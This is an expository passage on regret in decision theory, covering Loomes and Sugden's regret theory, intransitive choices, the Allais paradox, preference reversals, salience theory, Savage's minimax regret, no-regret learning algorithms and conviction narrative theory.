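Let C(x) = x, so that each pound is worth the same, and let Q(d) = d^1.5 for gains, with Q(−d) = −Q(d) for losses. W pays £10 more than X on red, blue and green, while X pays £30 more than W on yellow. Each £10 gap counts for 31.6, so the three together count for 94.9, while the single £30 gap counts for 164.3. The person therefore chooses X, accepting that they will probably do slightly worse, because choosing W risks one large regret.

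X loses to Y in the same way. Y pays £30 more on green and £10 less on each of the other colours. Z then beats Y because of blue, and W beats Z because of red, which brings the person back to where they started. (W and Y tie, as do X and Z, because their gaps are all of 20 and cancel out.)

Each ticket has a one-in-four chance of paying each of 0, 10, 20 and 30. Expected utility and prospect theory therefore give all four tickets the same value, as must any other function of a ticket's own payoffs and probabilities. A function that also depended on the colours could not explain the choices either, because it would have to do the impossible and value X above W, Y above X, Z above Y, and W above Z.

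Regret theory and expected utility don't always make different predictions about two options with matching payoffs. In the earlier example of two bets on opposite sides of a coin, each bet risks a regret of 10 and offers a rejoicing of 10, so both theories predict indifference. They differ on the tickets because one ticket pays much more than the other in one case and slightly less in several others.

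Fishburn's theory does not produce this cycle either. It weakens both transitivity and independence, as *SSB utility theory and decision-making under uncertainty* explains, and represents preference by a function of two lotteries that changes sign when they are swapped. The theory defines a lottery only by its payoffs and their probabilities, so the four tickets are the same lottery, and comparing a lottery with itself must give zero, which means indifference. Preferences can therefore cycle only among lotteries whose payoffs or probabilities differ. In Loomes and Sugden's theory, they can also cycle among tickets with the same payoffs and probabilities, because the theory compares payoffs state by state.

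The person choosing tickets is still maximising something, which Sugden describes as the expected value of experienced utility, including feelings about what might have been. Bell went further and suggested that expected utility, with regret included in the outcomes, might become a more convincing guide for decision-makers as well as a better description of them. But the £30 that W pays on red comes with a rejoicing of 10 if the person turned down X, and 30 if they turned down Z. Somebody writing a reward for one pair of tickets could include these feelings, but would have to rewrite W's reward whenever the alternative changed, because W has no value that stays the same from one choice to the next.

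Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, built a regret-based model in which people may be intransitive among gambles close to one another and transitive among gambles far apart, or the other way round. In their view, intransitive choices over small bets in a laboratory need not mean that people also choose intransitively among investments or insurance policies.

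### How regret produces the Allais paradox

Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox uses smaller sums than the original. In the first choice, one option is $2,400 for certain and the other is a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 and a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and most people take the chance of $2,500. Expected utility rules out this combination, as in Allais's original, because the second choice differs from the first only in removing a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 from both options.

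With the same Q as before and money counted in hundreds of dollars, the riskier option in the first choice has a 33 per cent chance of doing better by 1 and a 1 per cent chance of doing worse by 24. Since Q(1) = 1 and Q(24) = 117.6, the sum is 0.33 × 1 − 0.01 × 117.6 = −0.85, so the person takes the certain money. A straight-line Q would give 0.33 − 0.24 = 0.09, which favours the gamble. The results differ because the original Q gives more weight to the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400.

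In the second choice, suppose that a separate draw settles each option. There are then four possible combinations.

| $2,500 option pays | $2,400 option pays | Probability | Gap | Probability × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,400 | 0.1122 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 0.2178 | 25 | 27.23 |
| 0 | 2,400 | 0.2278 | −24 | −26.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4422 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about 0.55, so the person takes the $2,500 option. Either choice can now lead to a large regret, and the two regrets almost balance. The same person, with the same Q, has made both of the usual choices.

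Prospect theory explains the pattern by the weight people put on probabilities. They give a lot of weight to the 1 per cent chance of nothing when the alternative is certain, but very little to the difference between 33 and 34 per cent. The two explanations make different predictions if a single draw settles both options. For example, a bag could hold 100 numbered balls. Balls 1 to 33 pay $2,500 under the first option and $2,400 under the second, ball 34 pays nothing under the first and $2,400 under the second, and the rest pay nothing under either. Each option has the same payoffs and probabilities as before, so prospect theory predicts the same choice. Under regret theory, the possible gaps are again 1 with a probability of 0.33 and −24 with a probability of 0.01, so the sum is −0.85. The person should therefore switch to the safer option, and the paradox should disappear.

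Regret theory explains the Allais paradox only if people think of the options as separate draws. The usual wording of the problem doesn't specify whether the draws are separate, so the theorist has to assume that people see them that way.

### Preference reversals

In the 1970s psychologists found a pattern, which economists call preference reversal, that threatened more than the independence axiom. Peter Wakker, speaking at the same 2015 session as Sugden, illustrated it with two bets, a 97 per cent chance of $4 and a 31 per cent chance of $16. Most people choose the first bet, but when asked what each is worth to them in money, most put a higher figure on the second. If a bet is exactly as good as the sum a person names for it, and preferences are transitive, people should choose the bet to which they give the higher figure.

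Loomes and Sugden argued in 1983 that the three preferences form a cycle. Some bets that Han Bleichrodt showed at that session illustrate how. One ball, drawn from 100 numbered 1 to 100, decides the outcome of every bet.

| | 1–30 | 31–60 | 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| Likely bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure sum | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Suppose Q(d) is still d^1.5, but each extra pound gives slightly less pleasure than the last, with C(x) = x^0.8. The choiceless utilities of £4, £8 and £18 are then about 3.0, 5.3 and 10.1.

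- The likely bet beats the long shot. Its advantage on balls 31 to 60 counts for 3.64, against 3.17 for the long shot's advantage on balls 1 to 30.
- The long shot beats the sure £4, by 5.64 to 3.69, because missing £18 for the sake of £4 would be a large regret.
- The sure £4 narrowly beats the likely bet, by 2.11 to 2.02.

This person chooses the likely bet over the long shot, yet would sell the likely bet for less than £4 and the long shot only for more than £4. They have consistent preferences about every pair and made no mistake in naming either price.

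Psychologists offered a different explanation, that people respond differently when asked to price a bet than when asked to choose between bets. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that reversals occur mainly because people overprice long shots. A price is an amount of money, so people give the possible winnings more weight when naming a price than when choosing. If so, they would rather have the sure sum they name for the long shot than the bet itself, and their preferences don't form a cycle. In *Preference Reversal* (1989), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had already reported experiments designed to tell the two explanations apart.

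Sarah Lichtenstein, one of the psychologists who discovered the reversals, visited Loomes and Sugden in 1983. Sugden recalls that she took them for armchair economists who would have known that regret was not the real explanation if they had run any experiments. Loomes later came to much the same view about the size of the effect. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) found that preference reversal is not mainly due to intransitive choice, using a very general model in which people choose with some randomness. Wakker told the 2015 session that only regret theory and its successors offered a tractable mathematical account of reversals. But a theory can fit a pattern without identifying its main cause, and the case for regret as the cause of reversals is weaker than Loomes and Sugden first hoped.

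### Why more than two options cause trouble

A person facing all four tickets at once can't choose by the pairwise rule, because every ticket loses to another. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden argued that such a person need not keep switching between tickets forever. However, a theory still has to specify which rejected option the person regrets.

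In *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk*, Herweg and Müller (2019) describe two main proposals for how people compare an option with several alternatives. In the original 1982 paper, Loomes and Sugden proposed comparing each option with every other and taking a weighted average of the results. They hoped to work out later where the weights come from, but Herweg and Müller know of no such theory since. In 1994, John Quiggin proposed that people compare what they got only with the best they could have got in that state of the world, so they can feel regret but never rejoicing. Most applied work uses Quiggin's proposal.

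Quiggin's rule settles the four tickets. The best payoff on every colour is £30, so each ticket carries regrets of 0, 10, 20 and 30, and all four tie. But the answer now depends on which other tickets are on offer. Count each regret at its power of 1.5, as before, and add up the four colours:

- From W, X and Y, the person chooses Y, whose regrets total 211, against 228 for X and 254 for W.
- From W, Y and Z, the person chooses W, whose regrets total 211, against 228 for Z and 254 for Y.

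W and Y are on offer both times, unchanged. Replacing X with Z turns Y from the best choice into the worst, even though the person chooses neither X nor Z. Some shoppers may behave like this, but the theory is hard to apply because an economist must know every option a person considered and turned down.

Quiggin's argument rested on the seemingly mild principle that adding an option should not affect the choice if it does worse in every state than one already available, because nobody would regret missing it. Herweg and Müller point to evidence that such a decoy does shift demand between the other options. They add that researchers have applied regret theory mostly to choices between two options, and know little about how well any of these extensions predicts choices from larger sets.

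### Disappointment and attention

Regret differs from disappointment, which compares a result with what the *same* option might have given. Somebody holding ticket W when the spinner stops on yellow gets nothing and may be disappointed, because W could have paid £30. They would be just as disappointed if nobody had offered them another ticket. Bell and, separately, Loomes and Sugden developed theories of disappointment in the mid-1980s. The four tickets have the same possible payoffs and therefore the same possible disappointments, so disappointment alone cannot explain circular preferences among them.

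Carlos Laciana and Elke Weber combined regret and disappointment in one model. They found that the model produces the Allais pattern only if the correction to utility curves upwards for regret and downwards for disappointment. The weight of large differences relative to small ones therefore differs between the two feelings.

Salience theory poses a harder problem because it can predict the same choices as regret theory without assuming regret. In *Salience Theory of Choice under Risk*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012) suggest that people pay too much attention to states in which the options' payoffs differ strikingly, and so choose as if those states were more likely than they are. In one of their measures, a state's salience is the gap between the two payoffs divided by the sum of their sizes plus a constant. With a constant of 100, a state that pays $2,500 or $2,400, depending on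 the option chosen, scores 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02, while one that pays nothing or $2,400 scores 2,400 ÷ 2,500 = 0.96. On this account, people facing the first Allais choice focus on the 1 per cent chance of getting nothing and play safe. In the second, the most salient state is the one in which the riskier option pays $2,500 and the other pays nothing, so people take the risk. Like regret theory, salience theory predicts that the paradox depends on which payoffs occur together, and Bordalo and colleagues report that they could make it appear and disappear by changing this.

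Herweg and Müller proved that the resemblance is no coincidence. Any gap's regret value can be split into two factors:

Q(d) = [Q(d) ÷ d] × d

The second factor is the difference in utility. The first can represent the attention the state receives, and regret aversion ensures that it grows with the gap. For the tickets, the first factor is 3.16 for a gap of 10 and 5.48 for a gap of 30. So a person who dreads large regrets makes exactly the same choices as someone who never feels regret but gives a colour with a £30 gap 1.73 times as much attention as one with a £10 gap.

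The 1982 theory is therefore a special case of salience theory. The reverse is not true, because in salience theory a given gap can also become less striking as both payoffs grow. For example, the difference between nothing and £10 is more striking than the difference between £1,000 and £1,010. In the original regret theory only the gap in choiceless utility matters, and Herweg and Müller give an example that no choice of C and Q can reproduce. Loomes and Sugden's 1987 generalisation does cover this example. It allows the advantage of getting x and missing y to be any function of the two payoffs that changes sign when they are swapped, rises with x, and makes one large gap count for more than the smaller gaps that make it up. Salience theory with smoothly varying attention is a special case of this generalisation.

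Choices between pairs of gambles may thus show that people compare payoffs state by state, but not that regret is the reason. Information about the rejected option can help to separate the two. The psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg, also speaking in 2015, stressed that regret theory depends on people finding out what that option would have given. If they know they never will, they have less regret to fear, but the payoffs are just as striking.

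## Regret minimisation as a rule for planners and learning algorithms

Minimising regret can also be a rule for choosing, and a planner can calculate regret without feeling it or expecting anyone else to. Statistical decision theory uses regret in this way. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, stresses that the theory only recommends how to choose, so experiments on people's emotions cannot refute it.

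### Savage's rule

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald had studied the maximin rule, under which a planner considers only the worst result of each action and picks the action whose worst result is best. Savage thought this too pessimistic and suggested looking at the worst shortfall instead:

regret of action c in state s = (highest payoff any available action gives in s) − (payoff of c in s)

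The planner then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

*Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) describes a farmer who must choose a crop without knowing what the year's costs, harvests and prices will be. Suppose the farmer must plant the whole field with one crop.

| | Dry year | Wet year | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize (A) | 0 | 10 | 4 |
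| Soy (B) | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Maize earns 4 less than soy in a dry year, and soy earns 5 less than maize in a wet one. Minimax regret therefore favours maize, because its largest possible regret is smaller. Maximin favours soy, because its lowest profit is 4 and maize's is 0. Maximin ignores the profit of 10 that maize would earn in a wet year.

To maximise expected utility, the farmer would need a probability for a dry year. Soy has the higher average once that probability exceeds 5/9, so a farmer with no evidence about the weather would be basing the choice on an invented number. Minimax regret needs no probability. Whatever the weather, the farmer who plants maize ends up at most 4 worse off than someone who knew the weather in advance. Dominitz and Manski describe maximum regret as an action's greatest distance from optimality and find this an appealing reason to minimise it. They don't say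 that the rule is more intelligent than maximin or expected utility. Decision theorists agree only that nobody should choose a dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

### Choosing treatments with missing data

Manski has mostly applied the rule to medicine and public policy, where a planner lacks probabilities because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared on the treatment they didn't receive. Suppose half of a group of patients chose a new drug and 80 per cent of them recovered. If the other half had taken it, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered. The recovery rate for the whole group on the drug therefore lies between 40 and 90 per cent, and a larger sample would not narrow that range.

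Suppose also that doctors know from long experience that the standard treatment cures 60 per cent. Giving everyone the new drug could lower the recovery rate by 20 percentage points compared with the standard treatment, while giving everyone the standard treatment could leave the rate 30 points below what the new drug would achieve. A health service can reduce the largest possible loss by dividing its patients between the two. If it gives the new drug to 60 per cent of them, the loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points if the drug turns out badly and 0.4 × 30 = 12 points if it turns out well.

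*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general result. Let M(a) be the most by which treatment a could beat b, and M(b) the most by which b could beat a. The smallest achievable maximum regret is then M(a) × M(b) ÷ [M(a) + M(b)]. When either treatment might be better, a planner always achieves this minimum by splitting patients between the treatments or randomising. Many patients would find it hard to accept that two people with identical records would receive different drugs by lot. A planner using maximin avoids the lottery by giving everyone the standard treatment, however promising the new one looks.

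Manski's *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) considers doctors who use an estimated probability of illness to choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Computer scientists usually test such estimates by their accuracy on a held-back sample. Manski calls this unsatisfactory and would measure how much welfare the resulting treatment decisions could lose.

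Dominitz and Manski's paper on artificial superintelligence applies the argument to machines, with election polls as one of its cases. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent. If the penalty for an error is the square of its size, the minimax-regret prediction is the midpoint, about 50 per cent. This prediction avoids unsupported assumptions but is nearly useless. Pollsters get a more precise figure by assuming that people who don't respond resemble those who do, and Dominitz and Manski found that machine-learning researchers usually make similar assumptions to fill gaps in their data. They found no published machine-learning work that reported a range instead. They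 conclude that current AI is not on course to outperform people at choosing credible assumptions about missing data.

The survey covers the methods engineers publish, so it is weaker evidence about what a capable system could do if asked for a range. Minimax regret still requires credible assumptions, because a planner who wrongly leaves a state off the list of possible states gets a falsely reassuring maximum regret.

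AI researchers also use Savage's calculation to decide which questions are worth asking. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, while an operator held back facts like "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00". They calculated how far each possible plan fell short of the best plan, with and without the fact, and took the larger shortfall. The smallest of these figures across all plans was the regret of not knowing the fact. If the regret is zero, one plan is best either way and the agent need not ask. In a sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best possible profit but left the best recipe unchanged, so not knowing it had a regret of zero, whereas the true price of maltose changed the recipe. The four language models they tested uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered,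 and 32 to 41 per cent of similar-sounding facts that did not.

### The crop nobody plants

The standard objection to minimax regret starts when a seed merchant offers the farmer a third crop.

| | Dry year | Wet year | Regret if dry | Regret if wet | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maize (A) | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Soy (B) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Sorghum (C) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

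The farmer should not plant sorghum, which has the largest regret of the three crops. But adding sorghum as an option has doubled the regret of planting maize in a dry year, so the farmer should now switch from maize to soy. The switch is even odder because soy wins when all three crops are available, although maize beats soy when only those two are compared and also beats sorghum, with a largest regret of 8 against 10.

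The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others, a requirement economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that because minimax regret violates this requirement, no single ranking of actions can describe a person who uses it, and a theorist has to specify the choice separately for every menu. An objective function that gives each crop a fixed score therefore can't reproduce the minimax-regret choices. Maximin doesn't have this problem, and a farmer who follows it plants soy from either menu.

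Manski replied in 2008 that the farmer faces only one menu. He argued that advice should help people do well in the choice they actually have, and that consistency with choices they might have made from other menus doesn't help them. He pointed out that Chernoff had appealed to intuition and never argued that minimax regret leaves anyone worse off. By Manski's standard, any rule that avoids dominated actions is rational, and expected utility has no special status.

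Another reply is that sorghum is relevant because it shows that a dry year could have been worth 8, which makes maize a bigger gamble relative to what was possible. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that adding an action that is not strictly the best in any state cannot change a minimax-regret choice. If the merchant had offered a crop that earned 3 in a dry year and 4 in a wet one, the farmer's choice would have stayed the same. Shoppers do respond to such decoys, so the rule is less sensitive to them than people are. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses this weaker form of independence as one of the axioms that characterise a version of minimax regret.

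These replies work best when nature or circumstance determines the available options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any action that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if somebody adds a suitably designed option. Such an option does extremely well in the scenario where the favoured action is already best, so that regrets there outweigh all others, and terribly elsewhere, so that nobody chooses it. A merchant who wanted to sell soy could add one on purpose. Chernoff's objection matters in practice for public planners because they draw up their own lists of options, often with advice from interested parties.

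### External regret and why learners need chance

Savage's farmer chooses once. An algorithm that chooses thousands of times can learn from its results, and computer scientists measure its performance by external regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes the standard set-up. In each of n rounds the learner picks one of k actions, receives its payoff, and then sees what every other action would have paid. The regret per round is

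(total of the best single action − learner's total) ÷ n

A learner has vanishing regret, or "no regret", if this figure approaches zero as n grows, for every sequence of payoffs. The benchmark is fairly modest, at 500 over the umbrella walker's 100 days, when perfect foresight would have earned 700.

Choosing whichever option has done best so far can fail completely. Suppose a commuter each morning takes whichever of two roads has been clear more often, scoring 1 for a clear road and 0 for a jam. If the road she takes is always jammed and the other is clear, she scores 0 overall, even though one of the two roads was clear on at least half the mornings. Any other rule that doesn't randomise has the same weakness, because an adversary who knows the rule can predict which road she will take and jam it.

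Randomising solves the problem. In a method called exponential weights, the learner multiplies an action's weight each time that action succeeds, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With k actions, n rounds, payoffs between 0 and h, and a suitable learning rate, the expected regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k ÷ n). For three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.21 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

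### Regret matching in rock-paper-scissors

Regret matching is another such method, simple enough to do by hand. Hart and Mas-Colell introduced it in 2000 in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. After every round, the player updates a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, then chooses the next action at random in proportion to these totals, counting any negative total as zero.

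*An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) works through a game of rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. You play rock, your opponent plays paper, and you lose a dollar. Paper would have drawn, so your regret for not playing it is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so your regret for not playing it is 1 − (−1) = 2. Next time you therefore play paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The table continues the game through two more losses.

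| Round | You | Opponent | Total regrets (rock, paper, scissors) | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

After three rounds the totals happen to be equal, so you play each action a third of the time, which is the unbeatable strategy in this game. The totals won't stay equal, so the probabilities will keep changing sharply from round to round, and only their average over many rounds will settle.

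In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if each player's average regret is at most ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, so neither could gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy. To see why, suppose you have won an average of v per round. Since your regret is at most ε, no single action would have earned you more than v + ε against your opponent's average play. Since your opponent's regret is also at most ε, no reply to your average play would have held you below v − ε. The gap between these bounds is 2ε, which limits what either player could gain by switching. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) calls the theorem well known, and *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses it to bound the error of a game-playing system whose average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds.

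The guarantee is weaker with more players or common interests. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), which applied regret matching to a seven-player board game, explains that play in general approaches only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player could do better by committing in advance to one fixed action.

Regret-minimising algorithms became famous through poker. A complete poker strategy must cover every hand and every sequence of bets, so there are far too many strategies to keep a regret total for each. Counterfactual regret minimisation instead keeps a total for each action in each situation the player can distinguish, and the overall regret still shrinks. Programs using this method came to dominate the annual computer poker competitions, and in 2017 two programs that built on it, Libratus and DeepStack, beat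 professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

### When minimising regret is maximising reward

If the learner's actions can't change the benchmark, each extra unit of reward reduces external regret by one unit, so minimising regret is the same as maximising reward. This was true for the walker, whose umbrella doesn't affect the weather. It is also true against an opponent who always plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. A player who minimises regret ends up almost always playing paper, as does one who maximises winnings. The environment fixes the return of the optimal policy, so the same holds for decision regret, which some researchers think human feedback tracks.

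The equivalence no longer holds when other people react to what the learner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) considers a repeated version in which two players who both minimise external regret end up always defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two who play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move, earn 0.6 each.

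By the usual measure, the tit-for-tat players have very large regret. This measure compares each player's earnings with what constant defection would have earned against the other's recorded moves, which were all cooperative. It therefore assumes that the other would have kept cooperating regardless. A learner who lowers this regret earns less. Liu and colleagues instead compare earnings with the best a player could have earned if the others had responded to the different moves. Players can't always make this new regret vanish. The proofs that it can vanish assume limits on how strongly strategies depend on the past.

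Hartline's standard set-up rules out such cases by assuming that an action affects only the current round's payoffs. That assumption fails for the can-collecting robot even without an opponent, because searching now leaves less battery for later. If engineers want minimising regret to be the same as maximising reward for the robot, they must compare whole policies, including how each one affects the battery.

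Minimax regret can depart from expected utility even when nobody reacts to the decision. The farmer can't affect the benchmarks of 4 for a dry year and 10 for a wet one, and within either year, the crop with the least regret is also the crop with the highest profit. The difference arises when the farmer combines the years, because minimax regret subtracts each crop's profit from a different benchmark in each year and then counts only that crop's largest regret.

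### Savage's regret and regret theory

Minimax regret and the regret theory of Loomes and Sugden both compare options state by state, but they can lead to different crops. Suppose the farmer can plant only maize or soy and learns that nine years in ten are dry. With the earlier Q(d) = d^1.5, a person described by regret theory weighs soy's advantage of 4 in a dry year, 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, against maize's advantage of 5 in a wet one, 0.1 × 11.2 = 1.1, and plants soy. Minimax regret still selects maize because it does not use probabilities. Its defenders would not use it here, since they recommend it for cases where the farmer does not know how likely a dry year is.

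Quiggin's version of regret theory comes closer, because it also compares each result with the best available in that state. If dry and wet years are equally likely, it produces the same switch from maize to soy when sorghum becomes an option. As a person's aversion to large regrets becomes more disproportionate, the largest regret increasingly dominates the sum. In the limit, the person chooses as Savage's rule prescribes, provided every state has some probability. But that person is trying to avoid a feeling, whereas a health service dividing patients between two drugs is limiting how many recoveries it might lose.

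### Whether people behave like low-regret learners

Economists have tested whether people in repeated auctions and games achieve low external regret. A person can do so without thinking about missed chances. Hartline calls no regret "a lower bound on rationality", because anyone who always made the best reply to the others would also satisfy it. These studies therefore test how well people learn and provide little evidence about whether regret motivates them.

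The idea came from search advertising, where search engines auction the spaces beside their results. They see what advertisers bid, but not what a click is worth to them. Economists used to estimate that value by assuming that bidders had reached an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, made the weaker assumption that bidders have low regret. For each value a click might have, they calculated how much regret the advertiser's bids would imply, and they used this method to estimate click values in Microsoft's auctions. Nobody could check the estimates, because the advertisers' true values were unknown.

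In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) could check regret-based estimates of bidders' values because they had assigned the true values themselves. They put 120 people into groups of five to bid in 1,500 simulated auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, with each click worth between 21 and 45 coins depending on the player. The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more and more often, even in auctions where bidding one's true value was always best. But their regret fell with practice. In the second half of the session, they earned about 10 to 20 per cent less than the best fixed bid would have brought.

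Losses varied widely around that average. Players with the highest value per click lost less than 6 per cent of what they could have earned, while those with the lowest lost more than half, mostly by bidding too much. Nisan and Noti had assigned the values at random, so differences in ability or education cannot explain this. They suggest that low-value players, who do best by accepting the worst advertising spaces, find losing frustrating and keep trying to win. The sums were small because low-value players had little to earn, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to minimise regret. The regret-based estimates of players' values were at least as accurate as the equilibrium-based ones, though the improvement was seldom statistically significant.

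In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), Nisan and Noti relaxed the assumption further and supposed only that people are more likely to act in ways that leave less regret. In one of their examples, a player chooses between Up and Down, and an economist has to estimate x, a payoff that Up sometimes brings. The player's regret is smallest, at 0.12, if x is 13. It would be 0.33 if x were 10, and 1.47 if x were 16. A person could easily overlook a loss of 0.33, so x is more likely to lie below 13 than above it. Averaging all the possible values, with less weight on those that imply more regret, gives an estimate of 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

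Across 108 sessions of such games, the root-mean-square error was 3.4 for the equilibrium method, 3.3 for strict regret minimisation and 2.3 for the relaxed version. The relaxed version also did clearly better on the auction data. People's choices thus tend towards low regret without minimising it, and how close they come to the minimum depends on the size of the possible loss. *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (2020) found supporting evidence in a real market, where models of no-regret learning predicted advertisers' bids better than models in which advertisers make the best reply to their competitors at every step.

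## The case that people act on narratives when probabilities are unknown

Minimax regret lets a planner choose without probabilities, but the planner must first list everything that might happen. People also have to act when they can't write such a list, for example when deciding whether to divorce or start a business. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett argue in *Conviction Narrative Theory* that people then rely on a causal story. In their account, people adopt the story that seems to best explain their situation, use it to imagine what an action would lead to, and act if that future attracts them, without needing probabilities or utilities.

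### Why the probabilities may be missing

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, made a related argument in their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that nobody could discuss the probability of inventing the wheel before it existed, and that afterwards there was nothing left to be uncertain about: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." They advise decision-makers to begin by asking what is going on, and to use probabilities only for stable processes they understand.

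A sledge-maker could have put a 5 per cent chance on "somebody finds a better way to move heavy loads" without having any device in mind. That probability hardly helps the sledge-maker to choose, because the new device might replace sledges or create more work for them, so the sledge-maker can't say what a warehouse full of sledges would then be worth. The wheel argument is therefore stronger against the assumption that people can list the possible outcomes than against the assumption that they can assign probabilities.

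Some of the reasons Johnson and colleagues add are about the world. A virus mutates, so its past death rate doesn't determine the risk of catching it six months from now, and a single politician or scientist can change the course of a pandemic. Other reasons are about the mind. People don't know which of countless facts are relevant, can't think of every explanation, and can't do the arithmetic when one uncertain judgement depends on another. These mental limits support only a weaker conclusion, because a right answer still exists if the calculation is merely too long for people to do. Johnson and colleagues need the stronger claim that there is no right answer, because they think expected utility makes no sense in such cases even as an ideal.

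One of their examples is the head of a toaster company who is thinking of making blenders. If she followed Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, she might start with a 40 per cent chance that her engineers can't build the blender, 35 per cent that they can but it won't sell, and 25 per cent that it succeeds. But she has left out a rival's launch and a regulator's ban, and she has no reason to prefer 40 per cent to 20 or 70. Suppose success would earn €10 million and either failure would lose €3 million. With a 25 per cent chance of success, the expected profit is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 3 = €0.25 million. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected result is a loss of €0.4 million, so a small change in a number she more or less made up reverses the decision.

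Utilities can be missing too, because careers as a clarinettist and as a lawyer may be at least as hard to rank as the apple pie and lemon sorbet in Chang's example.

### What a narrative contains

Johnson and colleagues use "narrative" to mean a mental representation, which a person may never put into words. It can contain four kinds of relation.

- *Causal* relations link events to what brought them about. They may form a chain, a set of rival explanations for one event, or a web, such as the links a voter sees between interest rates, prices and jobs.
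- *Temporal* relations give the order and length of events, and group small events into larger ones.
- *Analogical* relations match the situation to a more familiar one. People who know little about central banks may picture one as a driver pressing the accelerator, with money in place of petrol.
- *Valence* relations mark events and people as good or bad. People tend to assume that bad things go together, so they expect inflation and unemployment to rise at the same time, although the opposite often happens.

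The relations affect one another. Someone who compares a new virus to flu sees masks as protection, while someone who thinks elites are profiting from the virus, as they did from the financial crisis, may see masks as part of the harm.

The definition is broad. A representation counts as a narrative if it has any one of the four kinds of relation and could include the others, so a recipe would probably qualify. Finding that people think in narratives is therefore not very surprising, and the theory's value depends on its claims about how people use them.

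### From an explanation to a decision

The toaster maker's decision can illustrate the process, with some invented details. She first has to explain the present. Toaster sales are slipping, but her engineers built a working blender in four months. One explanation is that the firm has grown complacent and the blender is a distraction. Another is that the firm is inventive but stuck with a dull product. She can't calculate which is more likely, so she uses rules of thumb, such as preferring a simple explanation or one that covers more of what she has seen. The second story feels right to her, though she isn't aware of applying any rules.

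She then uses that story to imagine the engineers finishing the blender, the shops that stock her toasters taking it, and customers who like the toaster buying it. She also imagines continuing with only toasters. She pictures one future for each choice, whereas a Bayesian would average over many.

She chooses between these futures by how they make her feel. The launch excites her, while another decade of toasters depresses her. These feelings may depend on general features of a situation, such as how pleasant, certain and controllable it seems, or on the goal she has in mind, such as keeping the factory open. Johnson and colleagues think that only a few goals are active at once and that people consider them in order of importance, so she doesn't have to measure profit, pride and jobs on a single scale.

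She also has to persuade the board, which she does by passing on parts of the story, much of which came from other people. According to the theory, stories that lead to successful actions tend to survive and spread, which would explain how people cope so well without probabilities. This is a weak point in the theory because, as Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett (2022) concede in *Narratives, Probabilities, and the Currency of Thought*, their reply to 27 commentaries published with the theory in 2023, a story can also spread because it is catchy or shows loyalty to a group.

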